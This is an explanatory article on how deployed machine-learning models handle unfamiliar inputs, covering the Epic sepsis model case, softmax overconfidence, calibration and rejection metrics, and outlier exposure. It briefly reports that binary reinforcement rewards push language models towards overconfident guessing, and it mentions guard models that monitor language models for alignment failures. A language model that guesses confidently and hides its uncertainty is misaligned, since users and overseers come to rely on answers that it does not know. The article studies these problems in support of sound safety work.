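# Training-time uncertainty and post-hoc guardrails for unfamiliar inputs to deployed machine-learning models

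## How deployed models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the two remedies

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed set of examples, but once it is deployed, some of the inputs it receives are unlike any of them. Most models have no built-in way to flag such inputs, so they produce an answer anyway, often with the same high confidence as on familiar ones. Engineers either train the model to signal its uncertainty or leave it unchanged and add checks, usually called guardrails, that flag or block inputs it should not handle.

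### A sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. The model calculates a score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019.

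They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At Michigan it was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

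Nothing in the output showed the problem. The scores at Michigan came in the same format and at the same intervals as they would have anywhere else. It took a retrospective study of nearly a year of admissions to find the gap.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar patients. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, mainly blames the labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. That mistake would have hurt the model's performance even on patients identical to Epic's own. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, a 2026 review of AI in integrated care, treats the case as an example of differences between development and deployment populations, which is too simple given the labeling problem Singh describes.

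Still, the model's performance does seem to depend on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.83 across external validations.

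COVID-19 was a more abrupt change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts grew by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

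Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, a clear improvement over the original. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold that works at one hospital may be badly wrong at another. More than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

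### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of shift

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. It is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different one. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, describe what a deployed model receives as a mixture of the two:

P(test) = (1 − π) · P(familiar) + π · P(unfamiliar)

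Here π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. Before deployment, nobody knows π or what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so collecting more training data cannot solve the problem in advance.

Researchers usually separate two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the right labels stay the same but the inputs look different, as with a blurred photograph or a scan from another manufacturer's machine. A robust enough model might still label these inputs correctly. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model never learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither label is right, so the best the system can do is decline to classify the picture.

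The Michigan patients were closer to covariate shift, since each either had sepsis or did not. The dispute over billing codes concerns what the label means, so it is neither kind of shift. It doesn't change the patient's record, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have had nothing to detect.

### Why a classifier has no room for "none of these"

The airplane example fails for a reason that lies in the arithmetic of the output. A neural network classifier first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class it knows. A function called softmax then turns these logits into probabilities. For class k with logit zₖ,

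pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Each probability is positive and together they add up to exactly one. Suppose the airplane gives a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, and the classifier reports "cat" with 95% probability.

Now suppose the logits are −4 and −7. Both are low, which might be evidence that the picture contains neither animal. But softmax discards this evidence because it depends only on the difference between the logits. That difference is still 3, so the output is again 95% "cat".

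Confidence is usually measured as the probability of the most likely class. With K classes, this can't fall below 1/K, so a cat-or-dog classifier is always at least 50% confident. The closest it can come to indicating "neither" is a 50–50 output, which it also produces for a blurry animal that could be either. Adding an "other" class lets the classifier assign probability to something besides cat or dog, but someone has to supply examples for that class, and they will cover only what that person thought of.

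Confidence on unfamiliar inputs is often far above the floor. One reason is that the network learned only the features that separate its classes, and an airplane may have some of the features that separate cats from dogs. Another is the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It keeps shrinking as that probability approaches 100%, so training keeps pushing the model to be more confident. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a steady push towards full certainty on every training example, however ambiguous. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, identify another cause in the random weights with which training begins. They found that networks could be highly confident before they had learned anything.

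A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Cheon and Paik trained simple image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that confidence exceeded accuracy under most conditions. The gap widened with larger networks and with fewer training images. The test photographs were familiar inputs, so a model can be overconfident even before any shift occurs. Good calibration on familiar data also doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. For the airplane, a calibrated model would give zero confidence to both "cat" and "dog", but a softmax over those two classes can't do this because its probabilities must sum to one.

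The alternative to a low number is abstention, where the system declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built this into a sepsis model called COMPOSER. Before it issues a risk score, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples from its development patients. If the match is too poor, it labels the case "indeterminate". In tests on past records from two health systems, it applied this label to roughly 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. At the second health system, whose data were not used in training, COMPOSER raised 78% to 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network. COMPOSER also differs from that network in other ways, so abstention may not account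 for the whole reduction.

### Language models in late 2026

A language model also uses softmax, to assign probabilities to the fragments of text that could come next. Unlike a cat-and-dog classifier, it can write "I don't know", but training often gives it no reason to. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this scheme encourages overconfident guessing.

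Today's models are far more accurate than those of a few years ago, but they may still have this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and only surface details change within a family. The study gave each model each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a single try succeeds, and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

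The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, because if every try were independent and succeeded 97% of the time, only about 61% of families would be entirely correct. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The stricter measure also widens small gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

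Kelly and colleagues used another language model to sort the wrong responses by type, so the shares are approximate. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses. They hedged or offered alternatives in 19%, ranging from 7% for OpenAI's models to 39% for Anthropic's. The researchers did not label correct responses, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning. In 8% of wrong responses, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after a key condition had changed. These errors are the clearest sign of the airplane problem in current language models. Most wrong responses, 73%, were errors of visual perception, and the study does not establish how much those images differ from anything in the models' training data.

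The researchers also kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday use. People working alone with pen and paper correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one per family, and the five best models scored higher than that on a single try.

### Two remedies, and who argues for them

A training-time method changes the data, the objective, the reward or the starting weights so that the finished model itself signals uncertainty. Cheon and Paik, at KAIST in South Korea, briefly warm up the model on random noise before real training starts. Their work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, and KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026) states the goal that “AI should be able to say ‘I’m Not Sure’ on its own.” For language models, Damani and colleagues at MIT developed RLCR, which adds a penalty to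 the reward when the model's stated confidence does not match whether it was right.

The best argument for training a model to estimate its own uncertainty is that a model judging its own answer can draw on the same internal representations that produced it. Damani and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their models stayed better calibrated on new kinds of question. The other argument is that it takes less computation. The strongest alternative they tested, a separate classifier that grades the model's answers, requires training and running two large models. Cheon and Paik also object that post-processing adds computation, and that it typically uses separate calculations for familiar and unfamiliar data when one well-calibrated confidence estimate should cover both.

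Both points need qualifying. Many post-hoc methods are not fully separate from the network, since they read its internal features directly. RLCR also adds work at deployment, because the model has to write an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure with each answer, though it can still avoid the need for a second model.

A post-hoc method leaves the trained weights alone. In its simplest form, it computes a score for each input, accepts the input if the score clears a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Krumpl and colleagues argue that such methods work on existing models, avoid the expense of retraining, preserve accuracy on familiar inputs and need no examples of unfamiliar ones. *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (2026), a newer example, cites the same advantages for adding a second model to estimate the uncertainty of the first. An operator can also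 replace a guardrail or move its threshold without changing the model, and a customer who buys a closed model may have no other option.

A post-hoc guardrail preserves accuracy only in the sense that the model's answers stay the same. The system gives fewer of them, because any threshold will reject some familiar inputs along with the unfamiliar ones. Training also affects how well a guardrail works. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of one image classifier and found that the same post-hoc scores worked better or worse depending on how each version had been trained.

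Li and colleagues doubt both approaches. They argue that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes an airplane, so neither its confidence nor its internal features can reliably show that an airplane is unfamiliar. They extend the criticism to training-time fixes such as outlier exposure, which trains the model to be unsure about sample outliers. Their argument concerns supervised classifiers, so it does not apply directly to a language model that has learned to state its confidence. It is strongest for semantic shift, where the model has never had to learn the distinction that would identify the input as new.

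## Deciding what to catch and how to measure it

Whichever remedy engineers choose, they first have to decide whether the system should catch every unfamiliar input or only the inputs that the model gets wrong. Either kind of system should catch an airplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, since neither label can be right. But the classifier may label a blurred cat correctly and mislabel an ordinary one. In that case, a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag only the blurred cat, and a detector of errors should flag only the ordinary one.

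### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong answers it stops, because stopping them is its purpose. They consider detecting unfamiliar inputs a poor proxy for this, partly because the line between familiar and unfamiliar is a matter of judgment. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. The photographs already looked different after the first step, but the network still got four in five right. Whether an answer is right is much clearer, at least on labeled test data.

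No perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs exists, but researchers simulated one to see how much it would help, using their knowledge of which collection each test image came from. They tested two networks on three familiar collections, each paired with nine unfamiliar sets, for a total of 54 tests. The unfamiliar sets covered new classes, altered images (such as blurred ones) and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network. In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors because the network made them on familiar images. It missed more in the tests with altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many images that the network had labeled correctly.

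Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) also complain, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, that most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs sets out to catch a classifier's failures but then tests whether the detector can tell two datasets apart.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that one score can do both jobs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compare the best possible score for each. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is the likelihood ratio

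p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

which depends only on where the input x is likely to come from. The model's answer does not appear in it. For catching errors, the best score is the expected loss on x, which is simply the chance of a wrong answer if every error counts equally. A photograph of a small dog that people often take for a cat can have a low likelihood ratio and a high chance of error.

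Paplhám and colleagues add a third target, regret, which is the part of the expected loss that the best possible model would avoid. The rest of the loss comes from ambiguity in the input. The distinction could matter when a person reviews the rejected cases, since an expert may do no better than the model on an ambiguous image. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on datasets in which several people had labeled each image, and some methods that ranked at the top for one target ranked at the bottom for another.

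Krumpl and colleagues found a similar split across their 56 versions of one image classifier. They tested maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and GRAM, which uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers. MSP separated right from wrong answers on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.85, while GRAM scored 0.50, no better than guessing. GRAM separated unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for MSP. They count this second result in GRAM's favor, because its score reflects the shift itself. Someone who wants to catch errors would count it in MSP's favor, because the unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones that MSP confuses both deserve a flag.

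There is still a good case for looking for unfamiliar inputs. A score computed from the model's outputs or internal features relies on the model working roughly normally, and a badly corrupted input can distort both the score and the answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, encountered this problem with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One of their monitors compared simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. Another looked for unusual values inside the network.

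The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 uncorrupted test images. The image-property monitor caught errors on 4.1% of all images, the internal monitor on 4.0%, and the two together on 7.1%, so they mostly caught different errors. The image-property monitor wrongly rejected 15% of images, and the internal monitor 7%. Under heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The internal monitor caught only a small fraction of these failures, while the image-property monitor rejected every image. But the image-property monitor was far too strict, since it also rejected nearly every image under the mildest noise, when the network was still right on 68% of them.

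Guérin and Delmas also co-wrote this study, and they kept their earlier standard. Even if a monitor is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, they score it by how many wrong answers it rejects and how many right answers it keeps.

Flags for unfamiliar inputs also have uses beyond deciding how to handle each input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes them as a possible trigger for retraining the model and revising its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe to use. They can reveal a slow change, such as plants growing around a farm robot, before anyone has checked the model's answers for errors. For language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a small guard model combined with a detector of unfamiliar inputs outperformed a guard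 model 20 times larger.

### Calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated confidence score can still rank answers badly, meaning that it doesn't reliably give wrong answers lower scores than right ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

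ECE = Σ (group size / total) · |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 7 percentage points, or 0.07. The result depends partly on how the evaluator groups the answers, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out.

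A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is 0.5. Conversely, a model with the same accuracy might report 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is a poor 0.42, yet rejecting every answer below 55% confidence would remove all of its errors.

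The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider it unsuitable for judging how well a system rejects its errors because it mixes calibration and ranking. For example, of the two models above, the one that always reports 80% has a Brier score of 0.16, while the one that separates its errors perfectly has a slightly worse score of 0.178. Changing the second model's 60% to 100% and its 50% to 0% would make its score perfect, but no such adjustment could make the first model's constant 80% separate right answers from wrong ones.

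Calibration still matters. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues that anyone weighing the expected costs and benefits of a decision needs the probabilities themselves to be right. A good ranking is enough, though, for a hospital that only wants to send its least certain 5% of cases to a specialist.

Rounding can also distort rankings. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, so their order is lost. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for spotting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

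### Coverage and selective risk

For a system that can decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. At full coverage, selective risk is the model's ordinary error rate. As the threshold rises, coverage falls, and selective risk should fall too if the score ranks errors well. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

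Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for error detection because it reflects both the model's accuracy and the quality of the score. AUROC alone can mislead when a method changes the model, because a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC.

Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, showed that AURC has a serious flaw too, because a few very confident errors can dominate the result. Suppose a model gives ten answers and one is wrong. AURC is 0.29 if the wrong answer has the highest confidence and 0.19 if it has the second highest, but moving it from ninth place to tenth changes AURC by only 0.01. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking got the better AURC because the other method made a few confident errors on ambiguous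 or mislabeled images.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the undetected errors by all inputs instead of only the answered ones before averaging over coverage. With accuracy a and the AUROC for separating errors from right answers, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the ten-answer example, the error now adds 0.10 in first place, 0.09 in second and 0.01 in last, so each step down the ranking reduces its contribution by 0.01. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. Both measures are meant for comparing methods, and their averages include thresholds that an operator would never use. For a particular deployment, Traub and colleagues suggest looking at selective risk at the chosen threshold.

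### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

Most studies of detecting unfamiliar inputs report AUROC together with FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows why AUROC alone is not enough. It compares two simulated detectors that have the same AUROC of 0.847, but one has an FPR95 of 46% and the other 80%.

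They also found that papers define FPR95 differently. Some, such as *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), treat familiar inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Others treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Under that definition, the simulated detector that missed 80% has an FPR95 of 46%. Readers have to check the definition before comparing figures from two papers.

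Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a new measure that rewards a wide separation between familiar and unfamiliar scores, arguing that this makes the exact choice of threshold matter less. They acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the result even though the ranking stays the same. This makes the measure hard to use for comparing methods whose scores have different scales.

AUROC can also change with the mix of inputs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example with three tasks, in each of which half of the answers are wrong. A score ranks the errors perfectly within each task, but gives every answer in one task a higher value than every answer in the next. Its AUROC is 1 on each task but only 0.67 on an equal mix of all three, because the mixed figure also compares wrong answers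 from one task with right answers from another. A second score with an AUROC of 0.71 on each task and on the mix would therefore rank below the first on every task but above it on the mix.

This also happens with real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalyzed 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B, an open language model, on four question-answering tasks, using 35 uncertainty methods. In 66 comparisons, the method that won on all four tasks lost on some mixture of them. Reversals were rarer in their tests on corrupted images. Of the 14 cases where one method won on all 15 types of corruption, they confirmed that 10 held for every possible mixture, found one reversal and could not settle the other three.

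### Near and far test sets

Results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the evaluator picks. Near test sets contain new classes that resemble the known ones, and far test sets contain classes that look quite different. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used two near sets, three far sets (one of textures), an "extreme" group with handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failures. The type of test set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of detector or the way the classifier had been trained, and the near sets were the hardest. A high AUROC on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that a detector will flag an unknown species of bird.

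Jaeger and colleagues object to how the word "near" is used. In their example of a classifier that tells apes from bears, a meerkat would count as near and a house number as far, but a breed of ape missing from the training data is nearer than either, and the classifier may well get it wrong. In their tests, detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs did best on far classes. Plain softmax confidence did better on blurred images and unseen breeds, which a test made up only of new classes would not have shown.

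Tuning a detector on the test outliers can make its results look even better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a score based on softmax confidence, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with three sets of unfamiliar images. When they picked a separate threshold for each set, so that ODIN missed unfamiliar images as often as it rejected familiar ones, both error rates were between 4% and 19%. With a single threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4% of one set, 11% of another and 51% of the third, which contained photographs of house numbers.

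Part of that jump comes from the stricter limit on false alarms, since the threshold tuned for house numbers also rejected 19% of familiar images. But an operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which outliers will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it on familiar data or on a separate set of outliers, then keeping it fixed for every test.

The same problem affects a detector's other settings. Krumpl and colleagues tuned theirs on a separate validation set that included unfamiliar images. This is sound practice, but it means that some post-hoc methods do need examples of unfamiliar inputs, even if only to choose their settings.

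### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Many benchmarks contain about as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, while a deployed system may see very few unfamiliar ones. For example, a system might receive 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. Its model gets 8% of the familiar inputs wrong and all of the unfamiliar ones. Its detector has an FPR95 of 30%, so it flags 5% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones. For now, this example assumes that the detector flags familiar inputs at the same rate whether the model gets them right or wrong.

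| | Familiar, right | Familiar, wrong | Unfamiliar, wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 91,080 | 7,920 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 4,554 | 396 | 700 | 5,650 |
| Answered | 86,526 | 7,524 | 300 | 94,350 |

Only 700 of the 5,650 flags, about 12%, are on unfamiliar inputs. The system now declines nearly 6% of inputs, but the error rate among those it answers falls only from 8.9% to 8.3%. Even a perfect detector, which caught every unfamiliar input and never flagged a familiar one, would lower the error rate only to 8% and catch only 1,000 of the 8,920 errors. Guérin and colleagues' perfect detector missed far fewer errors because unfamiliar images made up a large part of their tests.

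The same detector is much more useful when 20% of inputs are unfamiliar. About 78% of its flags are then on unfamiliar inputs, and the error rate among answered inputs falls from 26.4% to 14.7%. Its AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases, because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In a simulation in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), AUROC stayed the same when positive cases dropped from 50% to 1% of the data, but average precision, which summarizes the share of correct flags across thresholds, fell.

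For rare errors, *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) uses average precision and lift, which is the error rate among flagged cases divided by the overall error rate. In the 1% example, 1,096 of the 5,650 flagged inputs (19%) are errors, so the lift is about 2.2.

The assumption about familiar inputs matters a good deal. It roughly fits GRAM, whose scores were unrelated to whether the classifier was right on familiar images. With MSP, more of the flags on familiar inputs would fall on wrong answers. If a detector designed to catch errors flagged the same 5,650 inputs and a third of them were errors, the error rate among answered inputs would fall to 7.5%, which is lower than a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could achieve.

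The choice of target depends on where the errors come from, and the best way to find out is to label a sample of real inputs from the deployment. If most errors fall on familiar inputs, the system should aim to catch errors, and its operators should judge it by selective risk at a coverage they can accept. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is worth adding when such inputs are common, when errors on them are unusually harmful, or when operators need to know that conditions have changed. Operators should test the detector at the rate of unfamiliar inputs they expect and count how many correct answers it rejects.

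## Training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. The cross-entropy objective scores the classifier's predictions only on the training examples, so its confidence on other inputs is a by-product of the function it learned. For one large family of networks, mathematicians can work out how that function behaves far from the training data.

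### Why confidence grows far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

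Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate:

zₖ(αx) = α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ

Here vₖ contains the weights for class k in that region and aₖ is its constant. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit's lead over all the others grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of that class approaches 100%. The theorem covers almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition for a trained network.

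For example, suppose that along one direction the logit for "cat" is 0.5α + 1 and the logit for "dog" is 0.3α + 2.

| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 69% dog |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% each |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 73% cat |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 95% cat |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 99.99% cat |

Multiplying the input by 50 adds no evidence of a cat, yet the classifier becomes almost certain. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, only raises the multiplier at which this happens. With a constant of 10, the classifier reaches 95% confidence at α = 155 instead of 20.

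Pixel values have a fixed range, so images cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not apply to them directly. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Networks trained on three other image datasets gave similar results.

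A radial basis function network does not behave this way, because each logit depends on the distance between the input and stored training examples, and the class probabilities become nearly equal far from all of them. Many newer models are transformers, which typically use smoother functions than ReLU and normalize their internal values, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But their training objective also places no constraint on their predictions for inputs outside the training data.

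### Penalizing confidence on noise

One remedy is to include some unfamiliar inputs in the training objective. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the network's highest class probability on them. They made these images by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for one on which the network is more confident and applies the penalty there instead. The search takes 40 steps per batch, so training requires much more computation.

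The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial noise is noise that a similar search has altered to raise the network's confidence.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
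| Adversarial noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Classification accuracy barely changed. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.9% with ordinary training, 8.9% with the noise penalty and 8.4% with ACET. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the error rates were 32.0%, 32.7% and 32.2%.

The penalty worked on noise and carried over to photographs of house numbers, but it did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs show animals and everyday objects much like those in CIFAR-10. A network can learn to assign low confidence to noise without learning to tell a pickup truck from the trucks in its training data. ACET also did not remove the problem in the theorem. The median factor by which an input had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

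### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and continued its training with a two-part loss:

L = average of −log p_y(x) over training examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) over outliers

The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, where p_y(x) is the probability given to the correct class. The second part applies to outliers x′, which have no correct class, and is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. If a cat-or-dog classifier gives an outlier a 95% probability of being a cat, the second part is about 1.52. At 50% each, it falls to its minimum of about 0.69. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

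The training outliers came from large general collections. For the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number classifiers, the researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures collected from the web, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. For the text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the classifiers on different outliers, which they had not used to tune the method.

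Hendrycks and colleagues use the reversed version of FPR95, which is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. With softmax confidence as the score, outlier exposure cut this rate from 35% to 10% for CIFAR-10, from 63% to 39% for CIFAR-100 and from 64% to 28% for Places365, a set of scene photographs. It also raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.98 for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic.

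The extra training takes little compute. Most image classifiers were trained for ten more passes over the training images, and text classifiers for two passes over the training text. Using only 50,000 outlier images made little difference. The finished model takes no more compute to run than before. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible.

The choice of outliers matters much more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to the training images, but the classifier memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers. Images from a generative network trained alongside the classifier raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.88 to 0.90, while real images raised it to 0.97.

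The variety of the training outliers also matters. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average precision of 78.5% with ten outlier classes from CIFAR-100 and 85.1% with 30, but further classes added almost nothing.

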